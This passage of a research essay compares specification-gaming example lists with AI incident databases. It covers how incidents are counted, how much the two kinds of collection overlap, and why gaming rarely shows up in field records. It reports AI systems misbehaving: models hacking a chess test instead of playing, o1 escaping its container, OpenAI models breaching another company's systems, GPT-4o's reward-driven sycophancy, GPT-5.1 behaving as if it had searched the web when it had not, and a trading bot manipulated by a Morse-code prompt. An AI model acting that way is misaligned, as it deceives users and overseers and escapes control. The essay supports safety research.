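The agentic and cybersecurity group looks closest to the newer gaming examples, but it contains several kinds of incident. It includes the email-deleting agent, a trading bot that transferred $200,000 in tokens after someone prompted it in Morse code, and criminals who used AI tools to run ransomware. It also includes incident 1604, in which OpenAI models reportedly compromised another company's systems during an evaluation.

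### How one editor's research produced a cluster

Atherton warns against treating the themes as measures of how often each kind of harm occurred, because the batch partly reflects what editors chose to research and had time to process. His main example is Kosovo.

After reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election, he looked more closely at the local press and then worked backwards through earlier cases that had received little or no attention abroad. Judging by the incident titles, this added 15 of the 148 new IDs: 14 influence operations and one scam that impersonated the public broadcaster. The events run from August 2025 to May 2026, but almost all their IDs fall in two unbroken runs, 1513 to 1524 and 1529 to 1531.

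Kosovo, with fewer than two million people, accounts for a tenth of the incidents in the batch. Without those incidents, influence operations would drop from 25 IDs to 11, and from second place among the themes to a tie for sixth. A good part of the result came from one person's decision about what to read, but someone who saw only the table might conclude that political manipulation was nearly as common as fraud that summer.

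The research was still useful, because it recovered events that the AIID would probably have missed. But it filled the gap for one country and not for its neighbours, which made the record more complete and possibly more misleading for comparisons between countries. A similar search of another small country's newspapers might well find as many cases.

### What counts as one incident

Even if a search found every incident, counting incident IDs would give small and large incidents the same weight. One ID covers the puppy scam, another covers an investment fraud that used 15,500 web domains, and a third covers a fault in the chat service Discord's moderation system that reportedly led to wrongful bans for more than 8,000 users.

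*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses why no simple rule settles what counts as one incident. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The AIID records the whole affair as one incident. A separate incident for each family would reflect the number of victims better but make everything else in the database hard to find. News coverage also limits the choice. Reports on Tesla's Autopilot sometimes group a dozen or more fatal crashes under one investigation, without enough detail to separate them.

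Widely used products make the problem worse, since the same fault can recur wherever people use them. A chatbot with millions of users can mislead thousands of them even if it seldom invents facts. The AIID's editors can partly address this by grouping "variants" under the original incident. A variant is a separate event that involves the same system and has substantially similar causes and harms, and it does not need its own press coverage. Editors can still give a repeated event its own ID if grouping would hide something important, such as a different place or official response.

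Deciding how many IDs to give a campaign also takes judgement. Atherton and McGregor prefer one ID for an operation with common actors, tools and aims, but allow a separate ID for an event within it that is worth finding independently. The same event can therefore contribute to two incidents. In the Kosovo group, airport videos of voters supporting the politician Albin Kurti have one ID and videos of voters opposing him have another. Separate IDs make events easier to find but make the database awkward to use for statistics.

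Some harms can't be divided into separate events. Paeth and colleagues cite a report that YouTube's recommendations disproportionately showed election-fraud content to people who already doubted the result. It is hard to identify any one viewer as the victim, but the effect on public life could be serious. The AIID recorded this as an incident, but its current guide treats a statistical pattern as an issue rather than an incident unless a source identifies particular events, so an editor might decide differently today.

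### Uncertain facts and late entries

Editors usually work without access to the system or the company's records. Paeth and colleagues distinguish information that is unavailable to outsiders from information that nobody can recover. A company may know which version of a model it was running without publishing that detail. In other cases, the logs never existed or someone has destroyed them. Mandatory reporting would help only where the information still exists.

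Causation is uncertain because no record can show what would have happened without the AI system. Editors express much of this uncertainty through wording. Nearly every title in the May to July roundup contains some form of "reported", "alleged" or "purported". Separate sets of labels can also mark a cause as known or only potential.

Dates are often unclear too. In the Dutch case, nobody can say exactly when the algorithm began to contribute or when the harm ended, since some children went into foster care. For an ongoing harm, editors use the earliest date they can document, falling back on a lawsuit or news story. Two incidents in the roundup are dated 1 January 2020, which probably means only the year was clear.

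Events can also enter the database long after they happen. Incident 1476 concerns a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, after police allegedly relied on facial recognition. The AIID added it in 2026, nearly five years later. Such additions change the totals for past years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) cautions, so charts of the same years can differ depending on when they were made.

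Journalists nevertheless use the counts to describe trends. Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reports of AI incidents rose 50 percent year on year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. Harm may well have increased as more people used AI, but the number of incidents added also depends on editing. Atherton counted 108 new IDs from November 2025 to January 2026. Judging by the numbering, another 109 followed over the next three months, before the 148 that included the Kosovo research.

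In mid-November 2026, the newest entry on the AI Incident Database's home page was incident 1828. The total is probably slightly lower, since editors retire an ID when they merge duplicates. Agarwal and Nene gave the total as 759 in September 2024, so the database has more than doubled since then. Some of that growth comes from editors adding older events, such as the Maryland arrest, but the ID numbers don't show how much.

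## How much do the two kinds of collection overlap?

People often say that gaming lists and incident databases have little in common, but nobody seems to have published a count of the overlap. The forum post *Strongest real-world examples supporting AI risk claims?* gives the usual view that almost all the examples in the gaming collections come from demonstrations and toy environments, while the incident databases have plenty of real events but don't relate them to types of failure in a way that makes comparison easy. The post's author guesses that most incidents have no bearing on the failures AI safety researchers worry about, though some probably do.

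The amount of overlap depends on what counts as a match. Entries in the two collections might describe the same event, as with the boat race. They might describe different events with the same mechanism, in which a system scores well on its objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. Or they might fit the same broad label, such as "specification failure". At least 7 percent of the entries in one copy of the gaming list describe events that are also in the AIID. The share of AIID incidents with a label that could mean gaming is 45 percent under one scheme and less than 1 percent under another.

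### The same event in both

The later copy of Krakovna's spreadsheet, *Goal Misgeneralisation*, has 69 entries. One general search of the AIID and four searches by name for entries that seemed likely to match found five of them. The other 64 have not been searched for, so five is a minimum.

| Gaming list entry | AIID incident | Machine-assigned label in the AIID | Clearly specification gaming? |
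|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | 65 | AI pursuing its own goals | Yes |
| Elite Dangerous weapons | 38 | Lack of capability or robustness | No, probably a networking fault |
| Bing threatens a user | 503 | Exposure to toxic content | Doubtful, training objective unknown |
| Bing gets the date wrong | 511 | Lack of capability or robustness | Doubtful, training objective unknown |
| Galactica invents papers | 399 | Misinformation | Doubtful, could be simple inaccuracy |

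The older copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries and includes only the first two of these matches. The known overlap rose from 3 percent to 7 percent of the list as it expanded to include chatbots and other language models. The matches make up only about 0.3 percent of the roughly 1,600 AIID incident IDs that Atherton reported by the end of July 2026, but the gaming list is so short that even if every entry had an AIID record, they would make up only about 4 percent of the database.

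All four entries that come from released products have incident records. Among the other 65 entries, which are mostly simulations and games, the boat race is the only known match. The result for products is solid, but the result for the rest is weaker. Some matches may have been missed, because hardly anyone would think to search an incident database for entries such as the simulated pancake robot. Ten more matches would still bring the total to only 15 of 69, or 22 percent.

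Searching by name could easily miss a match, because the AIID's titles often leave out the detail that made a case famous. The boat race is under "Reinforcement Learning Reward Functions in Video Games", Galactica is under "Meta AI's Scientific Paper Generator", and the title for Elite Dangerous refers only to an "imbalanced game". A thorough check would compare the source documents behind each entry. The best place to look for a sixth match is probably among the laboratory cases that reached the press. One example is CycleGAN, an image-conversion program that hid information about an aerial photograph in the street map it produced, which it later used to reconstruct the photograph. The older copy of the list cites a TechCrunch story for this entry.

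Shared sources also explain most of the matches. In four of the five cases, both collections cite the same document: OpenAI's post for the boat race, a Digital Spy news story for Elite Dangerous, a tweet by Seth Lazar for Bing's threats (*Incident 503* in the AI Incident Database), and an MIT Technology Review article about the model's three days online for Galactica. The exception is Bing's mistake about the date. The gaming list cites a Reddit post and the database's *Incident 511* starts with a tweet, but both describe a chatbot that argued with someone who wanted to see the new Avatar film, so they are probably about the same conversation.

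The same event can also be defined more broadly in one collection than in the other. The gaming list's entry on threats covers one exchange, in which Bing told Lazar that it could blackmail and hack him and then deleted the message. Incident 503 also covers Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany whom the chatbot called a potential threat after he published its internal rules. The entry therefore matches only part of the incident, and counting conversations would give a slightly different overlap.

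A shared event matters for predicting failures in the field only if it is a real case of gaming, and most shared events are doubtful. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 38* describes an AI system in Elite Dangerous that "went rogue" and began to create weapons. PC Gamer's *Elite Dangerous patch stops AI developing WMDs* reports that Zac Antonaci, the developer's head of community, blamed a networking fault. If he is right, the computer-controlled pilots weren't pursuing a score, so the event wasn't a case of gaming.

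The chatbot cases are harder to judge because outsiders don't know exactly how Microsoft trained Bing. A threat might have come from a reward the model had learned to exploit, or from imitating hostile conversations in its training data. Galactica produced inaccurate text that looked like scientific papers, which resembles meeting the letter of an objective without its intent. But the AI Incident Database's *Incident 399* describes a generator that sometimes produced bad science, and a model that didn't know enough would do the same.

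This leaves the boat race as the only clear case of gaming among the five, and it harmed nobody. So the search found no event that was both a clear case of specification gaming and a real harm from a deployed system. This supports the usual view more strongly than the 7 percent figure does, but the search was small and the list stops in 2023.

### Laboratory cases since 2024

The best-known recent examples of gaming are experiments with language models, and they are too new to appear in either copy of the spreadsheet. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, researchers told models to win against a chess engine. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they act, often hacked the test instead of playing fairly. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 did this by default, whereas GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to do it only after the researchers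 told them normal play wouldn't work. The researchers compare this with an incident OpenAI reported in 2024, when its o1 model got out of the software container meant to confine it during a cybersecurity test.

The search of the AIID did not cover these cases, so it is unknown whether either has a record there. Probably neither does, because the editors presume against including failures that stay inside testing, and a rigged chess game in a laboratory harms no one. The database does include a test that affected an outsider, incident 1604, the reported break-in by OpenAI models during an evaluation.

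The OECD monitor is more inclusive. One of its records, *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), describes an experiment in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on an AI alignment problem. The agents recovered 97 percent of the performance gap the task measured, far more than human researchers did, and also found ways to hack the reward. The machine-written summary mentions concerns about future risks to safety and control but does not mention anyone being harmed.

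A reward-hacking experiment can therefore appear in an incident database even if nobody deployed the system or suffered harm. For recent laboratory work, a comparison would probably find more overlap with the OECD monitor than with the AIID. But much of the extra overlap would reflect newspapers' interest in laboratory results, and it wouldn't show that customers were experiencing the same failures.

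### The same cause label

Several groups have labelled parts of the AIID by cause, but their labels measure different things. This makes it harder to find gaming in the database by comparing labels, which looks quicker than matching individual events.

The CSETv0 scheme has three labels for failures inside an AI system. "Specification" is the broad label for unintended behaviour, "robustness" means that the system operated unsafely because of its environment or inputs, and "assurance" means that people could not adequately monitor or control it. The AI Incident Database lists 45 incidents under specification, 35 under robustness and 16 under assurance, with another 22 unclear. These add up to 118, more than the roughly 100 incidents in the sample, because an incident can have more than one label.

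The annotators classed 72 incidents as accidents, meaning that harm arose from unexpected behaviour, but didn't give at least 27 of them the "specification" label. They must therefore have applied the label more narrowly than its definition suggests, though it isn't clear from the published definition where they drew the line. They gave the label to the boat race, which involved an exploited score, but also to the Elite Dangerous weapons, which were probably caused by a networking fault, and to Facebook's mistranslation of "good morning", which seems to have been caused by poor Arabic.

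The result is very different for a narrower label, subdomain 7.1 on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page. It covers AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals or values, and the definition includes reward hacking as one way this can arise. The page doesn't give a count for 7.1, but it lists 261 incidents in the parent category, failures of AI safety and capability, and 253 of these belong to subdomain 7.3, lack of capability or robustness. That leaves eight for 7.1 and the category's three other subdomains together, so 7.1 has at most 0.8 percent of the 988 labelled incidents. The boat race is probably in 7.1.

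The figure of eight is closer to a count of incidents whose press coverage reads like a story about misaligned goals than to a rate of reward hacking in the field. The language model that assigns MIT's labels works from the reports in the AIID. A news story about a chatbot that gives dangerous advice will usually describe the advice and the person who took it, and rarely the reward used to train the chatbot. Each incident also appears to get only one subdomain. If a chatbot had learned to please users by encouraging them, and one of them came to harm, the incident would most likely go under toxic content.

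### How annotators infer a cause from the news

The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme, or GMF, is a more careful attempt to find technical causes. Its annotators record what the system was for, how it worked and why it failed. They mark each label "known" if they think it almost certainly applies and "potential" if it probably does. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page gives the five most common causes at each level:

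| Known cause | Incidents | Potential cause | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization failure | 68 | Limited dataset | 26 |
| Unsafe exposure or access | 47 | Distributional bias | 25 |
| Lack of transparency | 42 | Generalization failure | 24 |
| Distributional bias | 39 | Incomplete data attribute capture | 20 |
| Misinformation generation hazard | 36 | Underfitting | 15 |

Generalization failure means roughly that a system performs badly on cases unlike those it learned from. Distributional bias is a skew in the data, and underfitting is a failure to learn the patterns in it. Neither list includes a label for a misaligned objective, and the page gives no count for one. If annotators use such a label, it can have at most 36 known cases and 15 potential ones, because with more it would have replaced the fifth entry. These limits are too high to show that gaming is rare, but they show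 that annotators blame data and generalization more often than a misaligned objective.

Differences in the types of system may explain part of this. The most common known purposes in GMF are autonomous driving (37 incidents) and face recognition (24), and the most common technology is visual object detection (74). Systems like these mostly learn from labelled examples, whereas many systems on the gaming list search for whatever behaviour earns the highest score. A face recognition program can misidentify someone without exploiting a loophole.

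The other part of the explanation is how annotators arrive at a cause. Pittaras and McGregor demonstrate this with incident 72, in which a mistranslation led to an arrest. The annotator starts with the system's purpose, translation, which is obvious from the news. The annotator then looks up earlier incidents involving systems with the same purpose, such as gender bias in Google Translate and a Chinese app that translated "black foreigner" as a racial slur.

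The annotator then looks for clues about the technology. One news passage mentioned that Facebook had recently moved to neural machine translation, which justifies the label "Neural Network". Another said that Arabic has many dialects and is particularly difficult for translation software. From this and what experts know about languages with little training data, the annotator infers the causes "Limited Training Data" and "Distributional Bias".

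The inference is reasonable, but each step rests on less direct evidence. The purpose and technology come from reports about Facebook's system, while the causes come from general knowledge about translation, since none of the quoted passages describes the data Facebook used or the score it trained the system to maximise. Even if "misaligned objective" had been the true cause, an annotator could hardly have identified it from this material. Looking up similar incidents may also lead annotators to favour familiar explanations, such as skewed data if it was blamed for earlier translation errors.

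Pittaras and McGregor acknowledge the uncertainty in their labels. In their pilot, annotators with PhD-level expertise labelled 41 incidents, and slightly more than half of their labels were "potential". They gave each incident an average of 3.78 technical causes, so generalization failure was not necessarily the main cause of the 68 incidents counted under it. Even a "known" cause is an expert's confident judgement from the outside.

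Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 incidents from the AIID and the AIAAIC Repository by hand for *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. They found a different pattern, in which most incidents involved failures in how people used the technology and malicious use was prevalent. They coded each incident by the technical or human issue that contributed most directly to the harm, with options such as hallucination and failure of safety guardrails. This is sensible for a study of harm, but it tends to hide gaming. If a company had rewarded a model for confident answers and the model had learned to invent facts, coders would correctly record "hallucination" but not the reward that led to it.

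### The same mechanism: recommendation systems

A shared mechanism is the most useful kind of overlap for anyone who wants to know whether laboratory examples predict failures in the field, but it is also the hardest to establish. Someone has to find out what a company optimised and what it wanted, then show that the system did well on the optimised objective by failing to do what the company wanted. Krakovna's rule in *Specification gaming examples in AI* also requires the behaviour to be clearly a hack, not just a poor solution.

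Recommendation systems tuned for engagement are an obvious candidate. Such a system chooses posts or videos that it predicts people will click on, watch or share. If the company really wants people to see things they value, engagement is a proxy, and the system could raise it by showing material that people find hard to ignore but later regret viewing. Clicks would then play the same role as the targets in the boat race.

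In the AIID, CSETv0 tags nine of its roughly 100 incidents as involving a recommendation engine, and GMF gives content recommendation as the known purpose in 16. But these labels only describe what a system was for. In the YouTube case, for example, the system could have recommended election-fraud content mainly to people who already doubted the result because it was rewarded for engagement, or because it matched videos to viewers' interests exactly as its designers had planned.

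It can also be hard to tell what a system's designers wanted. A company that sells advertising may want engagement for its own sake. If so, a system that keeps people watching has done what its designers intended, even if it leaves viewers worse informed. The harm would be just as real, but it would come from a conflict between the company's interests and the public's. It wouldn't count as specification gaming, because the definition concerns only the designers' intentions. Companies usually describe their aims more generously, and outsiders can't easily tell whether those stated aims guide the engineers.

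A company could test this by retraining its recommender on people's considered judgements of what had been worth their time, and changing nothing else. If the harmful recommendations then became much rarer, that would be good evidence that the engagement reward had caused them. Without such evidence, the engagement case shares a plausible mechanism with the cases on the gaming list but shouldn't pass the rule about clear hacks.

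A recommender that makes millions of people slightly angrier over several years also fits awkwardly into an incident database. Li and colleagues point out that the AIID and AIAAIC define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up gradually are unlikely to appear in either. Their study is about generative AI, but the same limit applies to recommenders.

### The same mechanism: the GPT-4o update

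The second candidate is stronger. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people and endorsed their ideas whether or not they were good.

OpenAI's own account, published the following month, gives details that news reports usually lack. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, although some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

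The company wanted helpful and honest answers, and it optimised a mixture of rewards that included users' approval. People tend to approve of agreement, so the model could gain approval without giving better answers. Similarly, the simulated hand in Christiano's experiment gained approval by only seeming to grasp its object. The main difference is that GPT-4o's judges were its customers, who may have recognised the flattery and liked it anyway.

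The evidence for the causal link is good but incomplete. The behaviour appeared with the update, and the people best placed to diagnose it identified the new thumbs-up reward as part of the cause. However, they had made several changes at once and reported no experiment that isolated the effect of this reward. Another change may have been the main cause.

The GPT-4o case probably belongs on a gaming list, with a note that the reward was only one suspected cause. Anthropic discusses sycophancy as an example of specification gaming and describes it as giving users what they want to hear even when it isn't honest or true. Krakovna's list already has an entry for sycophancy, but the GPT-4o case is a better example because OpenAI disclosed a specific reward and an outcome it had not wanted.

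Its place in the AIID is less certain, and none of the five searches covered it. Under the current rules, editors would classify a general change in a chatbot's manner as an issue unless a source identified a specific person harmed by the flattery. If someone had stopped taking medication because the model praised the decision, for example, editors could record that as an incident. The entry would describe a dangerous answer to one person and might not mention the reward that linked the case to the gaming list.

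## Why would the same kind of failure reach one collection and not the other?

Before a failure becomes an entry in any collection, somebody has to notice it, work out its cause and make it public, and the case then has to meet the collection's admission rule. The chance that a case of gaming goes on record as gaming is therefore a product:

P(on record as gaming) = P(noticed) × P(cause understood) × P(made public) × P(admitted)

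Each term is the chance that a case passes one step, given that it passed the steps before it, so the multiplication holds whatever order the steps come in. Researchers usually understand a failure before they publish it, while a product failure tends to be reported in the news before its cause is known, and the cause may never be found.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar funnel for incident databases, with six filters between a harm and an entry, and warns that the biases at these filters multiply. One filter is attribution, where somebody has to recognise the harm as an AI failure. To recognise it as specification gaming, the observer also has to know what objective the system had.

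### What a researcher sees and a journalist doesn't

A researcher who wrote the objective can watch both the proxy score and the real outcome. In CoastRunners, the score rose while the boat burned in a lagoon, so the loophole was hard to miss. A journalist who covers a product usually sees only the bad outcome. Without the score, the journalist can't tell whether the system did well on its objective but defeated the purpose, or simply performed badly, as Facebook's translator probably did.

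OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) illustrates how much depends on access to the score. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked its verbal habits and found that its use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175 percent. Anyone could see this in the responses, but OpenAI needed internal data to explain it. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions. Staff then compared training outputs with and without such creatures, and found that the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the outputs with creatures in 76.2 percent of the datasets they audited.

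Even with all this information, OpenAI found the cause only after it had started training GPT-5.5. OpenAI doesn't call the habit reward hacking, and a verbal tic is a borderline case at best, but an outsider investigating a more serious habit would have the same difficulty finding the cause. AIID editors would have had no reason to record the goblins because they harmed nobody.

Incident databases rely on journalists' accounts, so annotators have to infer causes, as they did for incident 72. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives another example, in which the AIID attributes a chatbot's offensive remarks about minority groups to "distributional bias". The news coverage would probably have looked the same if a reward had encouraged the remarks.

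Developers usually know more about the cause, but they have less reason than researchers to publish it. A researcher who finds a funny loophole can easily share it as an anecdote, whereas a company has to consider the legal risk. Journalists report some of these failures, but they need a story. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 child-related incidents from the AIID, the OECD monitor and the AIAAIC Repository, concludes that these sources favour acute, legally visible and socially alarming events. The sources are likely to undercount growing dependence on a chatbot and persuasion too subtle to notice, which are also the harms one would expect from a system that games engagement or approval.

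The chance that an incident is publicized also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI increases the number of reports, while familiarity leads to underreporting by making each incident less newsworthy, and suggests that the second effect is larger. Editors' interests matter too, as the Kosovo cluster showed.

Krakovna's list requires a clear hack, while the AIID requires harm or a near miss. A case can enter both collections, and be recognisable as gaming in both, only if it caused or nearly caused harm and outsiders can inspect the system's objective. Few cases are likely to meet both conditions.

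### A worked example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that, over some period, 1,000 gaming events occur in research and another 1,000 occur in products.

| | Research | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming events | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First step | Researchers notice half: 500 | A tenth harm an outsider: 100 |
| Second step | Researchers write up a fifth of those: 100 | A tenth of those reach the news: 10 |
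| Third step | A gaming list includes half of those: 50 | A tenth of the news stories state the cause: 1 |

The example assumes that researchers who notice gaming also understand it, since they wrote the objective, and that the incident database admits every case in the news. Gaming is equally common in both settings, but the gaming list ends up with 50 entries, while the database has ten records of gaming events. Only one of those ten is labeled as gaming.

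The two collections also have no case in common. The database excludes the research events because they harmed no outsiders, and nobody submitted the product cases to the gaming list. Krakovna's list does include four entries from released products, so the split between research and product cases is not quite complete.

Because the fractions multiply, modest changes to them have a large effect on the number of cases. The database would have eight cases labelled as gaming if each of the three product fractions were 0.2 instead of 0.1, and probably none if each were 0.05.

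The invented example's fraction of one in a hundred may be too high for some kinds of failure. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that in 2025, chatbots in the US encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in roughly 4 million conversations where users sought support. A search of the AIID found 12 matching incidents for that year. Only six were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, which is fewer than two for every million conversations. The comparison is rough, because the estimate extends OpenAI's figures to every major chatbot, and most of the 4 million conversations presumably did not end in an injury that a journalist could report.

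The example shows that records can be lopsided even when gaming happens equally often in both settings, but it doesn't rule out a difference in frequency. If products had only 20 gaming events and both settings recorded 5 percent of theirs, the result would again be 50 against one.

### Why the overlap cannot reveal the hidden total

Statisticians have a standard method for estimating what two incomplete lists have missed, called capture–recapture. Suppose a biologist catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A later catch of 80 fish includes 20 with marks. Marked fish make up a quarter of the second catch, so the 100 marked fish are probably about a quarter of the lake's population, which must then be around 400. In general, if the two samples contain n1 and n2 cases and share m of them, the estimated total is

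N = n1 × n2 / m.

The same idea works for events, and *No News Is Good News* (Hendrix and Salehyan, 2015) proposes it for event data whose sources miss some of the events of interest. It would be very useful if we could also use it to estimate how many gaming events neither a gaming list nor an incident database has recorded.

In the invented example, n1 is 50, n2 is 10 and m is zero, so the formula divides by zero. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) studies an estimator built on the same formula, which runs into the same problem. When no item appears in both lists, the estimator returns only a lower limit, which is the number of items already seen. In the example, that limit would be 60 gaming events, when the true number was 2,000. With one shared case the formula's estimate would be 500, and with two it would be 250.

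The real collections share a few cases, so the formula gives an answer, which is arguably worse than giving none. With 69 gaming entries, about 1,600 incidents and the five known matches, the estimated total is about 22,000. Counting only the boat race as a match raises it to about 110,000. It isn't clear what either number would measure. Most of the incidents aren't gaming and most of the gaming entries aren't harmful, so the lists are not two samples from one population.

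*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* sets out the conditions the two-list formula requires. The population must be closed, meaning nobody enters or leaves it between samples. Analysts must be able to match records of the same case. Every case must have the same chance of appearing in a given list, and appearing in one list must not affect the chance of appearing in the other.

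Matching AI incidents is difficult but possible, as the search by name showed. However, cases don't have equal chances of being included. A simulated robot that exploits a physics bug has almost no chance of entering the AIID, and a product that games its reward has almost no chance of entering Krakovna's list if that reward is secret. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) discusses a similar case, in which one list tends to capture people from region A and the other tends to capture people from region B. Analysts can sometimes deal with this by assuming independence only among people who share a recorded trait, such as where they live. Splitting AI cases into research and products wouldn't help much, because one of the two collections would be almost empty within each group.

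The lack of independence would bias the estimate, though it is hard to say in which direction. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that the estimate is too low when cases in one source are more likely to be in the other, and too high when they are less likely to be. Both patterns are present here. Research cases tend to be included in the gaming list but not in the AIID. Among cases that the press covered, however, an entry in one collection makes an entry in the other more likely, since four of the five known matches are based on the same source document in both. Checking for dependence between two sources requires at least one more source.

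A bad estimate can also look like a good one. Theodoro tested the method on logs of AI agents' actions, where the true number of actions was known. Under suitable conditions, the method's 95 percent interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 test runs, excluding 23 runs with technical faults. When the analysis used only two logs that lost records in the same outages, the interval contained the true number in just 10 of those 277 runs. In a separate simulation, records of actions that one source couldn't see were a fifth more likely to go missing than the rest. The interval then contained the true number in under 19 percent of trials, but it was barely wider than before, and nothing in the output would have warned the analyst.

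The method makes more sense when all the sources cover the same kind of event. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026), for example, uses several reporting systems that all record fatal incidents on one migration route. Comparing the AIID with the OECD monitor would be a closer parallel for AI. Both rely heavily on news, so the estimate would probably be too low, and duplicates in the OECD monitor would complicate the matching. It would also be an estimate of newsworthy incidents, so we would learn little from it about gaming that nobody recognised.

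### Gaming may really have been rarer in products

Incident databases may contain little gaming simply because products have done little of it. The recording model makes this obvious alternative easy to dismiss, but there are two good reasons to take it seriously.

One reason is how developers build products. The face recognition and driving systems common in the AIID mostly learn from labelled examples, so they have less opportunity to find loopholes than the trial-and-error systems on the gaming list. Once on sale, they usually don't try out new behaviour. This argument is weaker for recommendation systems that learn from users' clicks, and for recent chatbots, which developers do train on rewards.

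The other reason is that developers test products before releasing them. If testing removes the simplest specification problems, as Rudner and Toner expect, gaming should be common in development but rare in use. The cases developers catch will then mostly stay in internal records.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, gives some evidence on how well testing works. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next response, and used another model to check the responses for misbehaviour. After release, they ran the same checks on real traffic. One behaviour they tracked was "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that appeared in GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI, a training bug had rewarded superficial use of web tools, so the model used its browser as a calculator and behaved as if it had searched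 the web.

Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have revealed this behaviour before GPT-5.1's release. This supports the idea that developers can catch gaming early, but GPT-5.1 still reached the public with the fault. Even after the behaviour was known, they underestimated its rate in GPT-5.4, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversation turns and measuring 35.2 in use, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the error to differences between their simulated environment and the real product.

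Gaming can be rare per use but frequent in total, and still almost never appear in the news. The measured rate, about one turn in 2,800, is low by most standards and lower than the rate in experiments designed to provoke gaming. But a million turns at that rate would contain about 350 cases, and a popular chatbot handles far more than a million turns. A user who got the right answer to a sum would have no reason to suspect a fault or contact a reporter.

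The figure covers only ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data, excludes business and programming products, and depends on an automated grader. It also describes only one behaviour in one company's models. But it has a denominator, the number of occasions on which the failure could have happened, which neither kind of collection provides.

Incident counts can rise even as the failure rate falls. In the self-harm study by Mengesha and colleagues, matching AIID incidents rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025 because there were many more conversations. Over the same period, the estimated share of relevant conversations in which the chatbot responded badly fell from 60 percent to about a third.

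### Observations that would separate the explanations

Both explanations predict a small overlap between the two kinds of collection, so measuring the overlap more precisely won't distinguish between them. Their predictions differ about evidence that neither collection currently holds.

| Observation | If recording explains the gap | If rarity explains the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of product logs, checked for gaming | Many cases that no news story mentioned | Few cases |
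| Developers' internal investigations of known incidents | Some failures labelled as poor data or hallucination turn out to come from the reward | The existing labels mostly hold up |
| Records of testing before and after release | Gaming often survives testing and appears in use | Developers find gaming in testing and remove it |
| Known product cases, grouped by company and training method | Cases cluster at companies that publish their investigations | Cases cluster in products trained on rewards |

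The last comparison would be hard to interpret now, because the companies that have published such investigations also train chatbots on rewards. Searching users' posts would be another test, since it doesn't depend on what journalists find interesting.

The best of these tests is probably the random sample of logs. The discovery of calculator hacking is an early result of this kind. For chatbots, it favours the recording explanation, because the gaming occurred and an incident database would have been very unlikely to capture it. It doesn't show that gaming is as common in products as in research, since nobody has a comparable rate for research. Measuring one would require applying the same checks to ordinary laboratory runs, including those where nothing odd happened. For older products, such as face recognition, the rarity explanation still seems more plausible, though there are few measurements.

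*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring the probability that a system fails separately from the probability that a failure causes harm. It suggests logging near misses, including errors that someone catches before the system acts on them. It also argues that the most direct way to get denominators for these probabilities is to work with organisations that use the systems and hold their own audit data. News reports can't supply those denominators because they mostly cover failures that have already done damage.

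Outsiders can do part of this work without a company's logs. Williams and colleagues repeated their method with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and got weaker but informative predictions. An independent group could use such data to measure a form of gaming that someone has already described, but it would still need the developer's help to discover that training had rewarded an unfamiliar behavior.

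## What turns up when the reporting channel changes?

When an AI agent does something alarming, its user sometimes posts a screenshot. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, used such posts as a reporting channel and found 698 incidents in five months, few of which were in the AIID.

The researchers, from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, were looking for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what the system's developers or users intend. Most evidence of scheming comes from experiments, and critics object that some of these are artificial or even encourage the model to misbehave. Laboratory examples of gaming face much the same objection, so cases from ordinary use would be valuable. The researchers also collected "scheming-related" behaviour, a much looser standard that includes behaviour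 that is misaligned but not covert, or covert but not misaligned.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The search covered posts on X, formerly Twitter, from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI, include an image or a link to a shared chat, and contain either a term suggesting misbehaviour (such as "reward hacking" or "loopholes") or an expression of alarm (such as "holy crap"). The search returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline posts, discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420.

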